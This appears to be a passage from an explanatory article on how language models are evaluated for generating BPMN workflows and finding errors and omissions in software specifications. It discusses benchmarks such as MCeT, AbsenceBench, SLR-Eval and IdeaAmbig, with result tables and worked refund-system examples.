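About 50 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's diagrams differed from the reference only in small details of naming. The high acceptance rates suggest that a model can produce valid files when it gets specific error messages and several attempts.

The similarity scores are harder to interpret. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions from the reference diagrams, so they probably revealed more of the workflows than an ordinary problem statement would. Each score averages five measures, none of which compares the sequences of steps that the workflows permit. The structural measure compares totals, such as the number of symbols and arrows, and the researchers put all gateways in one category. The faulty refund workflow with exclusive gateways would therefore score close to 1.00.

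Matei and colleagues also didn't check whether the conditions at gateways were logically correct. In diagrams with a similarity below 0.5, they found that models often invented conditions that weren't in the description, because the engine would not accept a gateway without them. Requiring every workflow to run can thus encourage the kind of guessing that produces wrong business rules. Other diagrams lacked error paths that the description only implied, or merged several small steps into one. Merging steps lowered the score even when the meaning was right.

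A follow-up paper, *Automatic Generation of Executable BPMN Models from Medical Guidelines* (2026), criticizes earlier studies for never testing whether generated workflows make the same decisions as the reference when run on data. Evaluators can do a small version of this test by hand. For example, they can put the same ten refund requests through both workflows and compare the outcome and who is notified in each case.

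### Newer proprietary models

In *INSTRUBPM*, Çelikmasat, Özgövde and Aydemir (2025) tested how well GPT-5.1 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 families turned 180 short descriptions from the MaD dataset into diagrams. Later models had replaced all of these models by December 2026. The researchers also trained Qwen3 4B, a small open model, on about 21,500 other MaD examples.

| Model | Graph similarity to the reference |
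|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B after training on MaD | 99% |
| Qwen3 4B before training | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 41% |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% |

An untrained model with four billion parameters scored slightly higher than all the proprietary ones, which suggests that the score depends heavily on MaD's drawing conventions. GPT-5.1's score therefore doesn't show that it got most of the workflows wrong. The trained model had thousands of examples to learn these conventions from, and it even reproduced the dataset's frequent use of inclusive gateways, which BPMN guidelines advise against. Çelikmasat and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out specialization to MaD.

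The score also comes from the lenient kind of graph comparison, in which any symbol can match any other, so a score of 99% doesn't guarantee that the gateways or activities are right. Four practitioners preferred the trained model's diagrams to GPT-5.1's, but they also reported unnecessary chains of gateways and some unclear loops. The diagrams had no lanes, messages between organizations or deadlines, so the test didn't cover hand-offs or waiting.

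### Checking a diagram against the requirements text

Comparing a generated diagram with a reference diagram can make a valid alternative look wrong. *MCeT* (Ahmed, Song and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having a language model compare the diagram directly with the written requirements. The tool checks sequence diagrams, which show the messages that people and parts of a system send one another, in order from top to bottom. It doesn't check BPMN workflows, but their hand-offs raise similar questions about who acts, who receives the result and under what condition.

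MCeT makes three checks. It compares the whole diagram with the whole requirements text, each message in the diagram with the text, and each requirement with the diagram. It discards any problem found by either of the first two checks that conflicts with a requirement that passed the third.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the tool, running on GPT-4o mini, on 76 diagrams that GPT-3.5 had drawn from requirements documents. Engineers in an earlier study had listed problems in these diagrams. Two of the authors judged whether each problem the tool reported was real.

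| Check | Problems reported | Precision | Share of the engineers' problems found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole diagram against whole text | 134 | 0.58 | 34% |
| Each message against the text | 505 | 0.50 | 32% |
| Each requirement against the diagram | 885 | 0.86 | 59% |
| All three | 1,524 | 0.72 | 68% |
| All three, after discarding conflicts | 1,155 | 0.81 | 65% |

Most of the improvement came from checking one requirement at a time. This check had the highest precision, and the other two checks together added only six percentage points to the share of known problems found after the tool had discarded conflicts. Discarding conflicts removed 211 false reports but also 158 real problems, so a team working on safety-critical software might prefer to keep the full list.

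Checking each message is still useful for finding invented content, such as an error message that nobody requested. Checking each requirement might miss such content, because no requirement mentions it. The message check had low precision mostly because context was missing. For example, the model would report that a message lacked a condition when the surrounding part of the diagram already contained it.

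The tool also reported 391 real problems that the engineers hadn't listed, or about five per diagram. The engineers missed fewer distinct faults than that, because several reports can describe the same fault. Ahmed and colleagues repeated the test with stronger models on eight diagrams. Precision after discarding conflicts rose from 0.57 with GPT-4o mini to 0.84 with GPT-4o and 0.88 with DeepSeek-R1. All three models were old by December 2026.

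Evaluators could check a generated refund workflow against the problem statement in the same two directions. This check doesn't need a reference specification, but it can't reveal a hand-off that both the workflow and the problem statement leave out.

### Why four workflows are too few

In the Mess Management System study, Gemini 2.0 Flash found three of the four fairly simple workflows, and the other models found all four. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 0.51 to 1.00 for four out of four and 0.30 to 0.95 for three out of four, so the result is compatible with very different abilities.

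These counts also don't show whether the hand-offs were right. The scores for the text inside the workflows are more relevant, but they combine actors, decisions, exceptions and everything else. If only one of the four workflows involved a long wait, a model's success or failure on it could be due to chance or to some other feature of that workflow.

The template also limited what the study could test. It has no entry for parallel branches, so a model had no standard way to show that two activities could happen at once. In addition, all the human actors belonged to one institute. A refund that also involved a bank and an outside caterer would need messages between organizations, and each organization could be waiting for a different message.

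A better test would change one feature at a time. Evaluators could write a plain version of each process, then one with a second approver, one with two parallel checks and one with a deadline. Eight processes would give 32 workflows. If scores dropped only on the parallel versions, that would suggest the model has trouble with parallel steps. Evaluators would still need to run each workflow several times, because Lauer and colleagues found that some models produced very different diagrams from the same description.

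## Finding what a specification leaves out

An omission is harder to find than an error because every sentence in the specification may be correct. For example, a specification for absence refunds might cover the application, the approval and the bill, but not what happens when a student who got a refund for ten days comes back after six. To notice the gap, a reader has to know that students change their plans, or think to ask what happens when they do.

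Most real projects have no reference, so a reviewer has to find the gaps from the specification and whatever else they know.

### Errors leave evidence and omissions don't

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a very easy version of this task. It gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked for the missing lines. Across poems, number sequences and code changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an average F1 of 66.9% and GPT-4o 42.0%. Both models were also in the Mess Management System study. When the researchers inserted unrelated lines into the poems instead, Claude and two other models found almost all of them.

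Marking each gap with a placeholder improved the models' results by 35.7% on average. A requirements template may help in the same way, because an empty "exceptions" field is visible, but it has no field for a use case that nobody thought of.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a similar difference when models had no original for comparison. The models reviewed answer keys for vocabulary questions after researchers had either added two wrong entries or deleted two correct ones.

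| Model | Wrong entries caught | Deleted entries restored | Entries wrongly added to each complete key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 10% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86% | 15% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86% | 38% | 5.46 |

The largest of these old models restored the most entries, but it also added more than five to each key that was already complete. Some of its success may therefore come from guessing more often. The same problem can arise when an analyst asks a model for missing requirements, because a list of fifty suggestions will probably include a few real omissions.

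Omissions are also difficult for a model judge that has to support its verdict with a quotation, because it can't quote text that isn't there. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, 32.2% of reported wrong doses survived a verification step, compared with only 6.1% of reported omissions.

Models also miss many faults in the text a specification does contain. When Shefa and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 a hundred times on 13 requirements for a space-station device, it found a median of 33% of the problems that experts had identified. It also flagged 11% of the points where the experts saw no problem. So a model that does worse on omissions than on other faults may do poorly on both.

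### SLR-Eval

SLR-Eval is the largest test of how well language models find omissions in software designs. Hamblin, Jayarajan and colleagues (2026) published the first version, *SpecBench*, in May and renamed and expanded it later that year. It uses the public reviews that large open-source projects hold before a major change. An engineer writes a design proposal, experienced contributors criticize it, and the engineer revises it.

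The revised benchmark has 58 proposals from 2014 to 2025: ten from TVM and eight each from Kubernetes, vLLM, React, Rust, Linux and Python. The projects accepted all of them after substantial discussion. The 1,726 grading criteria consist of 904 deficiencies the experts raised and 822 revisions they settled on. A typical proposal has about 28 criteria.

An agent receives the original proposal and the project's code, and for most projects it can also search earlier design discussions. It lists the deficiencies it finds and proposes a specific revision for each, with no limit on time or the number of suggestions. The score is a weighted average with a penalty for contradicting the experts, so a score of 0.447 doesn't mean that an agent met 44.7% of the criteria.

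Hamblin and colleagues tested 23 agents, which were 13 models at various levels of reasoning effort. These are some of the results:

| Model and effort | Overall score | Finding deficiencies | Proposing revisions | Cost per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 0.447 | 0.489 | 0.393 | $4.89 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, xhigh | 0.420 | 0.468 | 0.370 | $3.47 |
| GPT-6 Astra, xhigh | 0.304 | 0.353 | 0.245 | $2.55 |
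| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 0.274 | 0.330 | 0.214 | $0.47 |
| Grok 4.6, medium | 0.254 | 0.342 | 0.166 | $1.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 0.139 | 0.199 | 0.072 | $0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro, medium | 0.077 | 0.146 | 0.008 | $0.45 |

Opus scored much higher with more effort, at about ten times the cost, but GPT-6 Astra scored slightly lower at its maximum setting (0.297) than at the one below it. GPT-5.4 had the best result in the first version, 44.4%, which is almost the same as Opus's score. The two results aren't comparable because the first version tested only finding deficiencies, covered five projects and limited the number of suggestions.

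Omissions made up 58.0% of the deficiencies, or about 524 of the 904. The other classes were ambiguity, inconsistency and ineffectiveness (a design that would fail to achieve its goal even if built exactly as described). The 23 agents did worst on omissions, finding 22.8% of them on average. That average includes some weak agents, so it understates what the best agent can do.

The agents' published scores for finding deficiencies average about 0.29 across all four classes. If the score for omissions were 0.23, the score for the other three classes together would be very roughly a third or slightly more. The comparison is loose because the scores are weighted and the 22.8% for omissions probably isn't, but it suggests that agents missed most deficiencies of every kind and did somewhat worse on omissions.

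The boundary between the classes is also uncertain. A model, GPT-6.1 Sol, assigned the classes, and many deficiencies could belong to more than one. For example, if a proposal sets a time limit without defining when it starts, a reader could call that an omission or an ambiguity.

Agents did better on problems they could check against the code. Opus 5.5 met 65.0% of the criteria on compatibility with earlier versions, while the average across all agents was only 11.1% on scope, rationale and design decisions. Agents also often found a problem without reaching the experts' solution. When they identified a deficiency for which the experts had settled on a revision, they met only 47% of the related revision criteria (60% for Opus 5.5).

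About 614 of the criteria (35.6%) were not met by any agent. Some of these probably required better reasoning. Others may be choices that nobody could infer, like the dining halls' maximum absence, but the benchmark doesn't label which are which.

### The gang-scheduling proposal

On one of the Kubernetes proposals, an agent found a real problem but missed what mattered most to the reviewers. Kubernetes runs programs on a cluster of computers, in small units called pods. Some jobs need several pods to run at once. Suppose two jobs each need four graphics processors (GPUs) on a cluster that has four. If the scheduler places pods one at a time, each job may take two GPUs and wait indefinitely for the other two. Gang scheduling prevents this by starting a group of pods only when all of them can run.

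The expert discussion produced 36 deficiency criteria and 34 revision criteria. Opus 5.5 at maximum effort made 32 suggestions and scored 0.525. Its results on three of the main decisions were:

| Problem in the proposal | The experts' decision | Opus 5.5's response |
|---|---|---|
| An application can have several groups of pods, but the proposal doesn't establish whether one may run if another can't | Groups are independent, and pods that need each other belong in one group | Never raised the question |
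| Placing pods one at a time can't by itself prevent jobs from blocking each other | Keep the simple method in the first release and place whole groups together in the next | Found the problem but left whole-group placement to an unspecified later release |
| Each application sets its own waiting limit, with no clear start or expiry, and could hold resources that others need | Remove the setting | Proposed removing it because the start and expiry were unclear, but missed the effect on other jobs |

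The first omission would be easy to make in the refund system too. The form and the rule might both be clear for a single absence. But if a student requests refunds for two absences on one form, and only one is within the limits, the caretaker might not know whether to approve that one or reject the whole request.

Opus also lost points for a plausible suggestion that nobody should be able to change the list of groups after creating it, because the experts had decided to let users change the groups' sizes. Either choice would fill a gap in the proposal.

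### What SLR-Eval can show about requirements

SLR-Eval tests how well agents review infrastructure designs, which differs from writing use cases and business rules. The agents can read the existing code and often the project's past decisions, whereas a dining hall's policies may exist only in the caretaker's memory. The agents also start from an engineer's draft, and a model writing its own specification might miss different cases than it would when reviewing one.

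Scoring against past reviewers also gives no credit for a valid point that no expert raised. This especially affects the revision scores, because several designs may solve the same problem. Opus's revision score of 0.393 measures how often it reached the experts' solution, and could understate how often its own solutions would have worked.

Hamblin and colleagues interpret the results as a large gap between agents and human experts. But a score of 1.0 represents everything that a group of reviewers raised and settled, and the study didn't test how much of that one expert would find alone, so the gap between Opus and a single experienced reviewer could be much smaller than the gap between 0.447 and 1.

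Training data may have the opposite effect and raise scores, because the proposals and most of the reviews were public before the newest models existed. Opus got its best project score, 0.70, on Linux proposals, even though agents had no archive of past discussions for them. It may have reproduced reviews from its training data, or those proposals may have been easier.

The comparison between kinds of deficiency is probably the result that transfers best to requirements, since the same agents reviewed the same proposals. It gives evaluators a reason to check for omissions separately instead of asking a model for "any problems".

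### Requirements from scattered sources

Analysts often have no single problem statement to start from. *Exploring the Use of LLMs for Requirements Specification* (Pasquale, Ragone and colleagues, July 2025) used two presentations and a collection of meeting minutes from a real project at Fincons Group, an IT consultancy. The project's software manages rights to films and other media, and the study covered the part that tracks when and where a company may distribute them.

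Three models that were old by December 2026, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, each summarized the documents and then wrote user stories and longer design documents from the summary. The researchers generated the user stories 30 times with each model, chose a representative set, and compared it with 19 stories written by the company's analysts.

GPT-4o's stories covered 12 of the 19 reference stories, a recall of 0.63. The paper presents the matches as diagrams and doesn't calculate recall for any model. All three models missed some of the same stories, which Pasquale and colleagues attribute to missing or limited information in the source documents, gaps the analysts could fill with knowledge that nobody had written down.

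The summaries may have removed information too. The models were instructed to exclude dates, locations and countries as irrelevant, although the software tracks where and when media can be shown, and the minutes covered differences between national markets. Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that summarizing increased the risk of losing important information. To find where a requirement disappeared, evaluators would have to look for it in the original documents, then the summary, then the output.

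A match could also hide an omission. One of the analysts' stories covers a basic search and how the system decides whether to run it synchronously (while the user waits) or asynchronously (in the background). GPT-4o had six matching stories, which divided the search by the kind of user and the rights involved. The paper quotes two of them, and neither mentions the choice between synchronous and asynchronous search. If the other four don't either, the analysts' story counts as found even though an important element is missing.

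The quality scores don't reflect these omissions:

| Measure | Analysts | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of stories | 19 | 13 | 20 | 14 |
| Stories with a fault in form, such as two goals in one story | 7 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Average quality, from 1 to 3 | 2.71 | 2.69 | 2.72 | 2.60 |
| Stories unacceptable on at least one quality criterion | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The average quality here comes from recalculating the five published criterion scores. The paper's own averages for the models are 3.00, 2.95 and 2.86, but these repeat the scores for internal consistency, apparently by mistake. Those averages would rank GPT-3.5 highest, while the recalculated ones show almost no difference between GPT-4o and the analysts. GPT-4o's stories were tidier than the analysts' but left out seven of the 19 topics.

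The analyst who wrote the original documents thought the models' drafts were coherent but lacked specific functionality and technical depth. She estimated that they could save 10% to 15% of drafting time. This is one person's estimate, and she was comparing the drafts with her own work.

### When the gap is the hard part

A model that can't find a gap in a specification may still help close it. *IdeaAmbig* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with descriptions of research methods. Its benchmark includes 163 real defects that people encountered when trying to reproduce or use published work. Incompleteness was the most common type, but the set also includes ambiguities and inconsistencies.

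The paper's main result is that the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recovered only 9.6% of the defects. That figure requires the model to identify the right defect and also assign it two correct category labels. Other measures give a fuller picture:

| Task for GPT-5.6 Sol | Success |
|---|---|
| Identify the defect and both categories | 9.6% |
| Identify the defect, when the prompt also requests categories | 16.0% |
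| Identify the defect, with no categories requested | 40.5% |
| Request the missing information without knowing the defect | 13.6% |
| Request the missing information after being told the defect | 80.6% |

The 40.5% score is the fairest measure of finding a defect. When the prompt also requested categories, 66.3% of the answers named a different defect from the one on record. Some of those may have been real concerns, as with the unmatched suggestions in SLR-Eval. But in an audit before the final corrections, 94.5% of the recorded defects were judged to be the valid, unique main obstacle in their descriptions, so real concerns missing from the record probably explain only a small part of the low score.

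In one example, a description of a neural network left out a calculation between two steps. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the description ready to implement. The remaining steps looked complete, so only someone who knew the method would notice the omission.

Ma and colleagues also had the model write code for 20 components with a deliberate gap in the specification. Of the resulting programs, 70% ran but only 30% implemented the intended detail. Giving the model the missing information raised those shares to 95% and 90%. A program that runs is therefore weak evidence that the specification was complete, because the model may have guessed what was missing.

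### Ways to look for omissions

Specifications for similar systems can show which subjects usually need requirements. In *Ask the Peers*, Parveen, Akbari and colleagues (2026) tested this with 11 categories of nonfunctional requirement, such as security and usability. They took real specifications, removed some or all of the requirements in certain categories, then ranked the categories by how likely each was to have a gap. The scores below estimate how often a category with a gap ranked above one without. A random order would score 0.50.

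| Method | Whole category removed | Category present but thin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with only the specification | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.1 with counts from similar projects | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| A formula that uses only the counts | 0.88 | 0.73 |

The formula is:

(average count in similar projects − count in this project) / standard deviation in similar projects

If other dining halls' specifications had four billing rules on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and this specification had only one, the score would be (4 − 1) / 1.5 = 2. That would be a good reason to ask the institute about billing.

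GPT-5.1 alone did no better than chance on thin categories because the specification doesn't show how much coverage is normal. The test favors the formula, though, since the researchers created every gap by reducing the counts. Counting also wouldn't reveal an exception missing from an existing rule. The researchers didn't try the method on functional requirements.

For functional requirements, evaluators can list the statuses a request can have and the events that might occur in each. This turns some omissions into visible blanks, much like the placeholders in AbsenceBench. Here is an invented example for refunds:

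| Event | Request under review | Request approved |
|---|---|---|
| The student cancels | Use case, alternate flow | Blank |
| The student returns early | Blank | Blank |
| The student leaves the meal plan | Blank | Blank |
| The caretaker is on leave | Blank | No effect |

Each blank is a question to ask the institute. Someone still has to think of the events. A model can suggest many more, and a caretaker can quickly cross out the ones that never happen. Before the caretaker reads the specification, it helps to ask them about recent requests that went wrong, because the text may draw their attention to the cases it already covers.

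To measure how well a reviewer finds omissions, evaluators can delete a few items from a complete specification and count how many the reviewer names. They should also give the reviewer a similar specification with nothing deleted, to count false alarms. The result may still overstate the reviewer's ability, because somebody had already thought to write the deleted items.
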